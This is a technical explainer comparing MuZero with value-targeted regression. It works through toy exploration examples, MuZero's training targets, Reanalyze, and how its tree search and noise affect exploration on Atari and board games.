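# MuZero, value-targeted model learning and exploration: what the Atari, Go, chess and shogi results show

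## The claim about MuZero and the concepts it needs

MuZero is a game-playing algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in 2019. It starts without the rules of the game, learns a model of how the game responds to moves, and uses that model to plan ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 57 Atari video games and on Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Researchers mostly trained earlier models to reproduce the next screen or the true state of the game. MuZero's model has to predict only the rewards, the moves that a search would recommend, and how much reward is still to come.

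The following year, Ayoub, Jia and three colleagues published *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020). They designed a learning algorithm called UCRL-VTR and proved a limit on how much reward it can lose while it learns. The algorithm fits its model of the environment to estimates of future reward, which they named value-targeted regression. It also explores "optimistically", which roughly means that it assumes the best about what it hasn't yet learned. In their introduction, they describe MuZero as independent and concurrent work that uses value-targeted regression as its main tool for building a model, and they note that it is highly competitive with the best alternatives on Atari, Go, chess and shogi. They write that this "reinforces the conclusion" that fitting models to values is a good approach.

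They raised a difficulty themselves. MuZero has no optimistic exploration, and value targets had worked badly without it in their own experiments.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still covers value-targeted regression alongside MuZero, which it calls "the empirical instantiation".

### A small game

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy game simple enough to work through by hand. A boat starts in the top-left cell of a grid with 10 rows and 10 columns. With every move it drops one row and shifts one column to the left or right (at the left edge, a move to the left just drops it). The player has two buttons. In each cell, one button moves the boat left and the other moves it right, but which does which varies from cell to cell, and the player does not know beforehand. The bottom-right cell has a chest,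 which the player opens by going right from there. It holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.001, and other moves carry no penalty.

The boat's cell is the state, a button press is an action, and the gains and costs are rewards. Ten moves make up an episode, after which the boat goes back to the start. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. "Press either button with probability one half" is a policy, and so is "always go right". The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that the player can expect from that state until the end of the episode:

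$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H \mid \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

If the chest holds treasure, always going right gives the starting cell a value of 0.99, which is the treasure minus ten small penalties. Random pressing gives the same cell a value of almost zero, because the boat opens the chest only once in 1,024 episodes and the penalties from the failed attempts cancel that rare win. A state's value therefore depends on the policy. The optimal value, $V^*$, is the value under the best possible policy. In longer games, designers often multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a factor of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

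A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and the player's action. For the boat, it is a table of which button leads to which cell. When chance plays a part, the model gives each possible next state $s'$ a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Model-based learning builds such a model from experience and uses it to work out a policy. Model-free learning estimates values, or a policy, directly from the rewards, without a model. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, model-free agents led on Atari before MuZero but were far behind in games such as chess and Go, where the best programs planned ahead using the rules they were given.

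Planning with a model means comparing actions by the following sum, where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The model enters this sum only through the average value of the next state. Value-targeted regression therefore fits the model so that the value it predicts for the next state matches the estimated value of the state the agent reached. Once the boat has gone left, it can never reach the chest, so the 45 cells below the diagonal all have a value of zero. The model can confuse these cells with one another without harm, as long as it is right about which button keeps the boat on the diagonal.

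Most games have far too many states to compute this sum for all of them. Tree search looks ahead only from the current position, by simulating possible moves and what might follow them. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many such simulations, concentrates them on the moves that have turned out well so far, and uses the results to choose the move to play.

### Getting to the chest

Nothing so far gives the player a reason to open the chest. Before the first visit, treasure and bomb are equally likely, so the expected prize is zero, while the trip costs 0.01. A player who goes by expected reward alone will turn left in every episode and never find out. Regret measures the damage. It is the total reward that an agent misses by not having acted optimally from the start, which over $K$ episodes comes to

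$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \right]$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. If there is treasure, a thousand episodes of turning left add up to a regret of 990. Theorists look for algorithms with sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

The most common remedy is dithering, which adds undirected randomness to the choice of action. An epsilon-greedy agent, for instance, usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability epsilon. Dithering helps very little in the boat game, because the boat has to go right ten times in a row and the agent's preference for avoiding penalties favors going left. Osband and colleagues show that the expected number of episodes before a dithering agent learns the best policy grows like $2^N$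 on a grid with $N$ rows. Even without the preference for going left, an agent that presses at random takes 1,024 episodes on average to open the chest when $N$ is 10, and about $10^{15}$ when $N$ is 50.

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable model still consistent with the data were true. Here, it assumes the chest holds treasure until it observes otherwise. The agent goes right wherever it already knows which button to press, and in each episode it learns the correct button for at least one more cell on the diagonal. It therefore needs at most $N$ episodes, which is ten on the small grid and fifty on the large one. Mistaken optimism tends to correct itself because, as *Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ayoub, 2021) explains, choosing an overrated option produces more observations of it, and these lower the estimate.

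### The apparent contradiction

The boat game also suggests why value targets might need optimism more than ordinary model fitting does. If a player expects nothing from the chest and fits a model to values, the best plan is to turn left, and every cell has an estimated value of zero. The regression target is then zero whatever a button does, so every model fits the data perfectly and the player learns nothing about the buttons. Fitting the model to the next cell would at least record where each button led. If the player instead assumes the chest holds treasure, cells on the diagonal have values close to 1 and the others zero, so a single press shows which button is which.

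This is an extreme case, but Ayoub and colleagues saw something similar in their small synthetic tests. Value targets did better than the standard method of predicting next states when used with optimism, but worse with epsilon-greedy exploration. On this evidence, MuZero should have struggled, because it uses value targets without optimism.

They answer that there is no contradiction. Smart exploration may be optional in some environments and is necessary in others, so an algorithm that has to perform reliably across a wide range of environments needs it. This is logically sound, since success in 60 particular games is compatible with a finding about the worst case. But the answer came after the results, and it includes no test for telling in advance whether an environment requires smart exploration. It also limits what MuZero's success can show, since good scores in games that don't require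 smart exploration don't establish how well value targets would work in games that do.

The amount of data also matters. In 20 billion moves, an agent pressing buttons at random could be expected to open the chest at least once on any grid of up to 29 rows. MuZero's larger Atari runs used 20 billion screen frames. With this much experience, exploration that incurs extremely high regret can still be good enough for a high final score. MuZero's main results are strengths and scores reached after long training, and they do not measure the reward the agent lost along the way.

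### Two wordings of the claim

The passage about MuZero exists in two versions from 2020, one in a preprint dated 2 June and one in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the preprint, Ayoub and colleagues wrote that MuZero does not use optimistic exploration "or any other 'smart' exploration technique". In the same sentence, they wrote that MuZero competed well despite this lack, and that this reinforced the case for value targets. On this reading, the missing exploration makes the evidence stronger, because the model had to succeed without it.

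The ICML version separates the parts of the argument. It first presents MuZero's results as evidence for value targets alone. It mentions that MuZero "does not implement optimistic planning" only later, to introduce the apparent contradiction. It drops the phrase about other smart techniques. It also qualifies its finding, which is now that optimism is "not optional in a worst case sense". Ayoub kept this wording in the master's thesis a year later.

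The narrower claim, that MuZero does not plan optimistically, is much easier to defend. In the paper, optimistic planning means keeping the set of all models consistent with the data, picking the one that gives the highest value, and planning with it. MuZero has one learned model and does not do this. Whether it lacks every smart exploration technique is more debatable, because it randomises its moves during training and its search gives extra weight to moves it has tried less often.

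In a later remark, the preprint describes MuZero as state of the art "on the Atari domain", while the ICML version says "on multiple domains". The ICML version therefore makes a more cautious claim about exploration and a somewhat stronger one about performance. It is fairer to judge the ICML version because it is the published one.

### What the claim depends on

How much MuZero supports value-targeted learning depends on four questions, and a favourable answer to one does not imply a favourable answer to the others.

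1. Is MuZero's training really value-targeted regression? Schrittwieser and colleagues place their method in a line of work on "value equivalence", and they train the model on rewards and recommended moves as well as on values. UCRL-VTR predicts real states and judges the prediction by its value, whereas MuZero's internal states need not correspond to real ones. The looser the match, the more MuZero's scores are evidence for a broad family of methods and the less for the one with the proof.

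2. Does MuZero explore, and how? If its random moves and its search amount to effective exploration, the puzzle about missing optimism mostly goes away. If they amount to dithering, MuZero should fail in games that resemble the boat and the chest, and Atari includes some games in which rewards are very rare.

3. Did it compete, and against what? "Highly competitive" covers two different comparisons. In the board games the opponent was AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans with the true rules. On Atari the main rivals were model-free agents, which trained on different amounts of data.

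4. Do the results credit the value targets? MuZero combines its model with tree search, large neural networks and a great deal of computing power, and a high score belongs to the whole combination. Singling out the value targets would take a comparison in which the rest of the system stays the same and only the targets for the model change.

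## What MuZero learns and how it is trained

MuZero took most of its parts from AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero from a neural network and a simulator that applies the rules of the game. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. Before every move, a tree search gets the possible next positions from the simulator and uses the network's outputs to choose which of them to search further.

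AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, the many numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities resemble those of the search. The last term penalizes large parameters. According to Schrittwieser (2020) in *MuZero Intuition*, the network can train towards the policy of a search that uses the same network because the search combines many value estimates, which leads to a better policy than the network's first guess.

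### The rules that MuZero does without

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero's search relies on the rules. The simulator supplies the position after each move, and it supplies the legal moves, so the search never considers an illegal one. It also detects the end of a game, where the search stops and uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned function. It gets a list of legal moves only for the actual position on the board, which is the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search may try any move, including illegal ones. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this does little harm because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that never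 changes, so the network should predict the same value however far past the end the search goes.

MuZero learns "without the rules" only in the sense that it has no rulebook to plan with. It plays board games in an environment that enforces the rules, lists the legal moves for the current position and reports the result. Its designers also fitted the inputs and outputs to each game. In chess, the network chooses from 4,672 possible moves and receives the last 100 board positions (AlphaZero received eight) so that it can predict draws correctly. The missing rulebook is what matters in a comparison with value-targeted regression, because that method also learns a transition model from experience.

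### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of a representation function $h$, a dynamics function $g$ and a prediction function $f$. All three are neural networks, and they train together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, the numbers MuZero uses to represent the current situation. In Atari, its input is the last 32 screen frames, in colour at 96 by 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions, which are included because pressing a button doesn't always change the screen. The network shrinks this input in stages to a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, which reduces about 1.2 million numbers to 9,216.

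The dynamics function, which is the transition model, takes a hidden state and an action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The new hidden state has the same form as the old one, so MuZero can feed it back in with further actions and search many moves ahead without a new screen or board. The superscript $k$ counts these imagined steps, while $t$ counts real ones. The function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always produce the same next hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events to future work.

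The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. It has the same role as AlphaZero's network, which takes a board position instead.

### One sample, from start to finish

While MuZero plays, it stores each observation, action and reward, together with the visit counts and the value estimate from the search. Training draws on this store. DeepMind released pseudocode for the whole procedure, and the copy that ipsec posted as *MuZero pseudocode* on the code-sharing site GitHub is detailed enough to follow a single sample:

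1. Draw a stored game and a position $t$ in it. In board games every position is equally likely. In Atari, MuZero favours positions where the search's value estimate was far from the value target, and then weights the loss to correct for this bias.
2. Encode the observations up to that position with $h$ to get $s^0$. The model receives no other observation for this sample.
3. Apply $g$ five times, each time with the next action that the agent really took. This is the unrolling, and it gives the hidden states $s^1$ to $s^5$ and five predicted rewards.
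4. Apply $f$ to all six hidden states, which gives six policies and six values.
5. Compare every prediction with the target for the corresponding real time step, and adjust the parameters of all three functions at once.

The total error, or loss, for the sample is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ L_{\text{policy}}\big(\mathbf{p}^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}\big) + L_{\text{value}}\big(v^k, z_{t+k}\big) \Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{reward}}\big(r^k, u_{t+k}\big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

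with $K = 5$. The targets are the observed reward $u$, the value target $z$ and the search policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The functions $L_{\text{policy}}$, $L_{\text{value}}$ and $L_{\text{reward}}$ measure how far each prediction is from its target. The reward sum starts at $k=1$ because no imagined action has produced a reward before then. The formula in the 2019 paper starts it at $k=0$, which is misleading. The pseudocode skips the reward there, and Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, also begin at $k=1$.

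With $K=0$ and no rewards, this would be AlphaZero's loss, and the dynamics function $g$ would get no training, because it learns only from steps 1 to 5. If the value predicted at step 5 is wrong, backpropagation traces each parameter's contribution to the error through all five applications of $g$ and then through $h$. Over time, $g$ learns to produce hidden states from which $f$ can predict well, and $h$ learns to produce hidden states that $g$ can carry forward.

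In ipsec's copy of the pseudocode, the encoded position has a weight of 1 and each of the five unrolled steps has a weight of one fifth. So for the policy and the value, the encoded position, which needs no transition model, counts as much as the five imagined ones combined. Training also halves the gradient each time it passes back through the dynamics function. These adjustments are meant to keep training stable, but they also mean that much of MuZero's training is still ordinary AlphaZero training.

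### Targets for reward and policy

The reward target is the reward the agent received. In board games there is no reward before the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss for these games.

For the policy, the target is the share of visits that each action received in the search at that time step. Suppose a search of 50 simulations spends 30 on firing, 15 on moving left and 5 on moving right. The target probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the network predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the policy loss is

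$$-(0.6 \ln 0.2 + 0.3 \ln 0.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.29$$

This measure is the cross-entropy, and it is lowest, about 0.90 in this example, when the network's probabilities equal the target. The visit counts come from a search inside the learned model, so the policy target depends on the model it helps train. Only the rewards and results come directly from the game.

### The value target

In board games, the value target is the final result, whether the game ends three moves later or two hundred. Atari games can last for 108,000 frames, and MuZero doesn't wait for the end. It adds up the rewards of the next ten steps and lets the search's own estimate stand for everything after them:

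$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}$$

Here $\gamma = 0.997$ is the discount factor and $\nu_{t+10}$ is the value that the search estimated ten steps later. This is a bootstrapped return. Say the agent scores 10 points on the third step and 50 on the eighth, and the search then puts the value of the position at 200. The target is

$$0.997^2 \times 10 + 0.997^7 \times 50 + 0.997^{10} \times 200 \approx 9.9 + 49.0 + 194.1 = 253.0$$

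More than three quarters of this target is MuZero's own estimate. This works as long as the agent receives rewards often enough to correct the estimates. If the agent has never come across a large reward, neither the observed rewards nor the bootstrapped estimate will reflect it. The boat that never goes right is in this situation, and unrolling the model for more steps would not change that.

Atari targets go through two more conversions. The first compresses large numbers by turning a positive total $x$ into $\sqrt{x+1} - 1 + 0.001x$. Negative totals shrink in the same way and keep their minus sign. The 253 points in the example become 15.19. The second conversion puts the target in the same form as the network's output, which for each value is 601 probabilities, one for every whole number from −300 to 300. It splits the target between the two nearest whole numbers. The 15.19 becomes a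 weight of 0.81 on 15 and 0.19 on 16, because $0.81 \times 15 + 0.19 \times 16 = 15.19$. To read a value from the network, MuZero averages the whole numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and reverses the compression.

MuZero treats Atari rewards the same way, so that one set of training settings works for games with very different scores. The maximum score in Pong is 21, while scores in Atlantis exceed a million. With squared error, Atlantis would produce far larger corrections than Pong. Schrittwieser explains that cross-entropy keeps the size of the corrections independent of the size of the scores. For board games, where every result lies between −1 and 1, MuZero keeps AlphaZero's squared error.

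The MuZero paper and its pseudocode handle the end of a board game differently. In the paper, the result enters only through the value, with no reward loss, and the network should keep predicting the same value past the end. In the pseudocode, the result is a reward for the last move, the network trains on that reward, and every later state has a value target of zero. Either version seems workable, but combining the paper's lack of a reward loss with the pseudocode's zero targets would make the search assign no value to a winning last move.

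### No picture of the next screen

The loss has no term for the next screen or board, and none that compares the hidden state with the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that they do not require the hidden state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, and that its numbers need no particular meaning. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the training in the same way, as a comparison of rewards, policies and values with no prediction of the next state or observation.

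The main argument for not having the model predict the screen is the effort it would take. A network that has to reproduce every pixel uses much of its capacity on scenery, and He and colleagues add that predicting images accurately takes considerable work in designing and training large networks.

The drawback is that the model learns only what helps it predict its targets. Two situations that have led to the same rewards, values and search policies so far can end up with the same hidden state, even if the difference between them would matter under a policy the agent has not tried. Training a model to predict screens would give it a signal to distinguish them.

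The model is trained on policy targets as well as values, even in board games, where the reward loss drops out. In Go, the policy target has up to 362 probabilities per position, while the value target is a single number. We can't tell from the formulas which target shapes the transition model most.

### Reanalyze

The visit counts and value estimates in a stored game gradually go out of date, because they come from searches with an older and usually weaker network. The observations, actions and rewards are fixed, since changing them would require returning the game to an earlier state. But MuZero can repeat the search at any time, because the search needs only the stored observations and the learned model.

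Schrittwieser and colleagues built a second version of the algorithm, MuZero Reanalyze, on this idea. It returns to old positions, runs the search again with the latest parameters, and uses the new visit counts as the policy target in 80% of updates. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) write in a later summary, *MuZero*, that this version used its model to re-plan past episodes 90% of the time in the Atari tests. The two figures may be shares of different things.

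Value targets are refreshed as well. Their bootstrapped part comes from a target network, a recent copy of the network that changes less often and so gives steadier estimates. This version of MuZero, which learns from less data, also shortens the bootstrapped return from ten steps to five and draws 2 samples per stored state instead of the standard 0.1. It gives value errors a quarter of the weight of reward and policy errors to keep the value function from overfitting, or memorising the stored data.

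Reanalyze produces new training targets for old experience, whereas many agents train on the same experience several times with the same targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the main reasons MuZero-style agents are data-efficient.

Old games show what an old policy did, and the current policy might act differently. Schrittwieser and colleagues addressed this concern in 2021, when they developed Reanalyze into a method of its own. They argue that the policy target is unaffected, because the new search starts from the stored position and does not depend on what the agent did next. A reward depends only on the state and the action, so an old reward is still correct. The value target does depend on the old actions, because it adds up five rewards from the old game. In their experience, the benefit of using real rewards outweighed this bias, though their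 explanation is speculative.

They also note that if an action never occurs in the stored data, the model can't learn what reward it brings, even with new searches. Reanalyze gets more out of the experience MuZero already has without adding to it. The extreme case is the 2021 paper's MuZero Unplugged, which learns from a fixed collection of games and never plays during training, so it depends entirely on the exploration of whoever produced the data. For hard exploration problems, Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest adding human demonstrations to the data, but they did not test this in the paper.

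### Settings and scale

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The main settings of the standard version were as follows:

| Setting | Go, chess and shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Observations encoded | last 8 boards (100 in chess) | last 32 frames and actions |
| Unrolled steps | 5 | 5 |
| Value target | final result | 10 steps of reward, then the search's estimate |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
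| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Mini-batches | 1 million | 1 million |
| Samples per mini-batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Stored experience | latest 1 million games | latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves |
| TPUs for training | 16 | 8 |
| TPUs for playing | 1,000 | 32 |

A mini-batch is the group of samples that MuZero processes before each update to its parameters. Every sample covers six positions, so a full run processes about 12 billion positions in a board game and 6 billion in an Atari game, many of them more than once. An Atari run took 12 hours on 40 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. That is 480 chip-hours, so one run for each of the 57 games takes roughly 27,000 chip-hours.

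In the board games, MuZero used more than 98% of its chips for self-play. Each move takes 800 simulations, and the search results become the policy targets, so most of the computing power went into producing targets rather than fitting the model to them. AlphaZero divided its chips similarly, with 5,000 for self-play and 64 for training, and it trained for 700,000 mini-batches of 4,096 positions. Its chips were from earlier generations, so the chip counts don't show which program needed more computation.

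### Earlier models trained on values

The idea of training a model through its value predictions is older than MuZero. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, objected that researchers usually trained a model separately from the planner that was going to use it, so the model was poorly matched to the agent's goal. Their network applies an abstract model $k$ times and combines the results into one estimate,

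$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\big(r^2 + \gamma^2(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}(r^k + \gamma^k v^k)\dots)\big)$$

where the model produces the rewards $r$, the discounts $\gamma$ and the final value $v^k$ itself. Training brings this total close to the return observed in the real environment. The individual steps are free. One imagined step could stand for a whole corridor, and an imagined reward need not match any real one. MuZero is stricter here, because it ties every unrolled step to a real action and a real time step.

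The predictron made more accurate predictions than conventional networks in random mazes and a simulated game of pool. Its model did not include actions, so it could estimate how a situation would turn out but could not compare possible actions.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions to the learned model. Its network encodes an observation as an abstract state, predicts the reward and next abstract state for each action, and estimates the value of that next state. It trains on reward and value errors over several unrolled steps, much as MuZero does. Schrittwieser and colleagues call it perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero, but it has no policy output and plans with a simple lookahead of a few steps. MuZero combines this kind of model with AlphaZero's tree search and policy target.

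Oh and colleagues also compared their value model with a network that predicts the next observation and plans ahead in the same way. This is close to the experiment needed to settle how much value targets contribute. In their test game, an agent has 20 steps to collect as many goals as it can in a small maze. When nothing in the maze was random, the two models were nearly equal, with average rewards of 9.29 for the value model and 9.30 for the observation model. When the goals moved at random and the agent's moves sometimes repeated, the value model scored 8.11 and the observation model 7.55, which was below the 7.85 of a model-free agent.

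The proposed explanation is that the observation model's predictions blur. If a goal may move left or right, a deterministic network that has to predict the next picture outputs one with half a goal in each place, and the value of that blurred picture is not the average value of the two real ones. The value model can predict the average value directly because it doesn't have to predict a picture first.

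The agents in this comparison explored with epsilon-greedy, so value targets can do well without optimistic exploration, at least in a maze with so many goals that an agent moving at random soon finds some. The comparison is also not fully controlled, since the observation model used two separate networks and the value model used one. An observation model that gave probabilities for several possible next images might not have produced blurred predictions. It is also doubtful how far the advantage carries over to MuZero, because Go, chess and shogi involve no chance and the Atari simulator is deterministic.

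## How MuZero searches and how it explores

MuZero runs a new tree search before every move. The search supplies training targets and also picks the move, so it largely determines what experience MuZero learns from. The search's selection rule contains an "upper confidence" bonus, but this bonus does not make MuZero explore optimistically, as a bonus of that name does in many other algorithms.

### Selection, expansion and backup

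The tree grows from a root node, which holds the hidden state for the current screen or board. Each edge out of a node represents an action. MuZero stores five things for every edge: the number of visits $N$, the average value $Q$ so far, the network's prior probability $P$, the predicted reward and the next hidden state. One simulation has three stages.

1. Selection. Start at the root and follow the edge with the highest score at each node, until the path reaches an edge that no simulation has followed before. The tree already holds the rewards and hidden states along the way.
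2. Expansion. Apply the dynamics function once to get the reward and hidden state at the end of the new edge, and the prediction function once to get a policy and a value there. The policy becomes the prior for the new node's own edges, which start with no visits.
3. Backup. Carry the new value back to the root, adding the predicted rewards on the way, and update the average and the visit count of every edge on the path. In board games the value changes sign from one player's move to the other's.

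The score in the first stage comes from a rule called pUCT, where the "p" refers to the network as a predictor of good moves:

$$\text{score}(a) = \overline{Q}(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C = c_1 + \log\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. The first term favours actions that have turned out well in this search. The second term, the bonus, is large for actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as an action is visited more. MuZero uses $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. With these constants the logarithm has little effect, since $C$ rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over the 800 simulations of a board-game search and barely changes in Atari.

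The bar over $Q$ marks a rescaled value. Priors lie between 0 and 1, while the value of an Atari position can run into the thousands and would swamp the bonus. MuZero therefore subtracts the lowest value in the tree so far and divides by the range:

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

This does not require knowing in advance how high scores can go. For board games, the copy of the pseudocode that ipsec posted fixes the limits at −1 and 1.

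### Choosing between three actions

Suppose MuZero is 40 simulations into a search in an Atari game with three actions. The values in the tree range from 180 to 220. Moving left has averaged 206 and moving right 202, which MuZero rescales to 0.65 and 0.55. It has not yet tried firing, which has a prior of only 0.01.

| Action | Prior | Visits | Rescaled value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
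| Left | 0.60 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.153 | 0.803 |
| Right | 0.39 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.281 | 0.831 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The next simulation goes right because that action has been visited less often, even though its value is lower. Suppose the simulation then adds one new action, for which the model predicts a reward of 10 and a value of 204 for the state that follows. The first step brings no reward, so the simulation's result for going right is $0.997 \times 10 + 0.997^2 \times 204 \approx 212.7$. This raises the average for going right from 202 to 203.

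The search is nowhere near choosing to fire. The bonus for firing grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, and if the other two values stayed as they are, the search would first try it after about 2,400 simulations, but an Atari search has only 50. Part of the reason is the zero in the value column. The pseudocode gives an action without visits a value score of 0, the bottom of the rescaled range, whereas an optimistic rule would start it at the top. The search therefore treats the action as though it were as bad as anything in the tree.

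### Simulated visits and real ones

The formula counts visits within one search. The pseudocode creates a new root for each move, so every count restarts at zero. The bonus includes no count of how often the agent has taken an action in the actual game. With the same prior, the bonus for firing would still be 0.079 whether MuZero had fired a million times in this situation or never.

Upper confidence rules come from the study of bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull gives the player new evidence about a machine, so the number of pulls measures how much the player knows about it. A visit in MuZero's search tree queries the learned model, which is deterministic, and produces no new evidence about the game. More simulations give a better estimate of what the model implies, but they converge on the wrong answer if the model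 is wrong.

Monte Carlo tree search does not account for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having seen too little data. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the method's original design, which assumed the true dynamics and no learned value function. With a learned model, the search can recommend arbitrarily bad actions wherever the model is inaccurate, and it cannot identify those places. An optimistic agent needs a bonus that depends on the real data and shrinks only as the agent collects more of it. Oren and colleagues built a search with such a bonus.

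The network carries information from earlier play into each new search through the prior and the values. But the prior works against exploration because the network learns it from earlier visit counts. An action that past searches rarely visited therefore starts the next search with a smaller bonus, whereas a novelty bonus would give it a larger one.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, put this relation to the prior into mathematical form. They showed that the shares of visits in AlphaZero's search, which MuZero also uses, approximate the solution of a separate problem:

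$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}} \Big[\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y})\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is a candidate policy, $\mathbf{q}$ holds the action values from the search, $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The search looks for a policy with a high value, while the KL divergence penalizes departures from the prior. With three actions and $c = 1.25$, the weight on the penalty is 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800, so longer searches rely more on the values. The "exploration" bonus therefore mostly limits how fast the policy changes. It does ensure that the search tries every action with a positive prior, but only in the limit of many simulations.

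### Where the variety comes from

The pseudocode runs 350 games in parallel for Atari and 3,000 for board games, and updates the network they use every 1,000 training steps. These games differ because MuZero adds noise to the search and some randomness to the choice of move. Without that randomness, all Atari games that started from the same state with the same network would be identical, because the simulator and the search without noise are both deterministic.

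The noise goes into the prior at the root. MuZero keeps three quarters of the network's probability and adds one quarter of a random vector $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, whose entries are positive and sum to 1:

$$P(s^0,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a, \qquad \boldsymbol{\eta} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$$

A small $\alpha$ concentrates the noise on a few actions. Silver and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. MuZero's pseudocode uses the same three values, and 0.25 for Atari. The text of the MuZero paper mentions Dirichlet noise only for board games and describes the Atari scheme as a variation, so the pseudocode is the only evidence that the noise was used for Atari.

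In the example, a draw that put 0.8 on firing would raise its prior from 0.01 to 0.21. The search would then try firing after about a dozen simulations. Whether it gave firing more visits after that would depend on the value the model predicted. The noise applies only at the root, so it does not help the search find plans that depend on an unlikely action several moves later.

After the search, MuZero draws its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts and a temperature $T$:

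$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

In Atari the temperature falls in two steps over the course of training. Suppose the noise has brought firing a single visit and the search ends with 35 visits for left, 14 for right and 1 for firing:

| Training steps | Temperature | Left | Right | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500,000 | 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Next 250,000 | 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.07% |
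| Last 250,000 | 0.25 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.00007% |

By the last quarter of training, MuZero would fire about once in 1.5 million such situations. An action with no visits has no chance of being chosen at any temperature, whereas epsilon-greedy gives every action a small probability at every step. In MuZero, an action suggested at random must first be visited by the search, and the model must then rate it highly enough.

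The schedule depends only on the number of training steps, not on whether the agent has found any reward. In a game where it has found none after 500,000 steps, exploration still declines.

In board games, the pseudocode uses a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves and then always plays the most visited move. The rest of the variety comes from self-play. The opponent is the same network, so it improves as MuZero does, and a tactic that wins now will probably stop working once the network has learned the reply. Every game also ends in a win, loss or draw, so even two players moving at random produce a good number of wins and losses to learn from. Random play in an Atari game provides no comparable signal when the first reward is far away.

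### What goes wrong with few simulations

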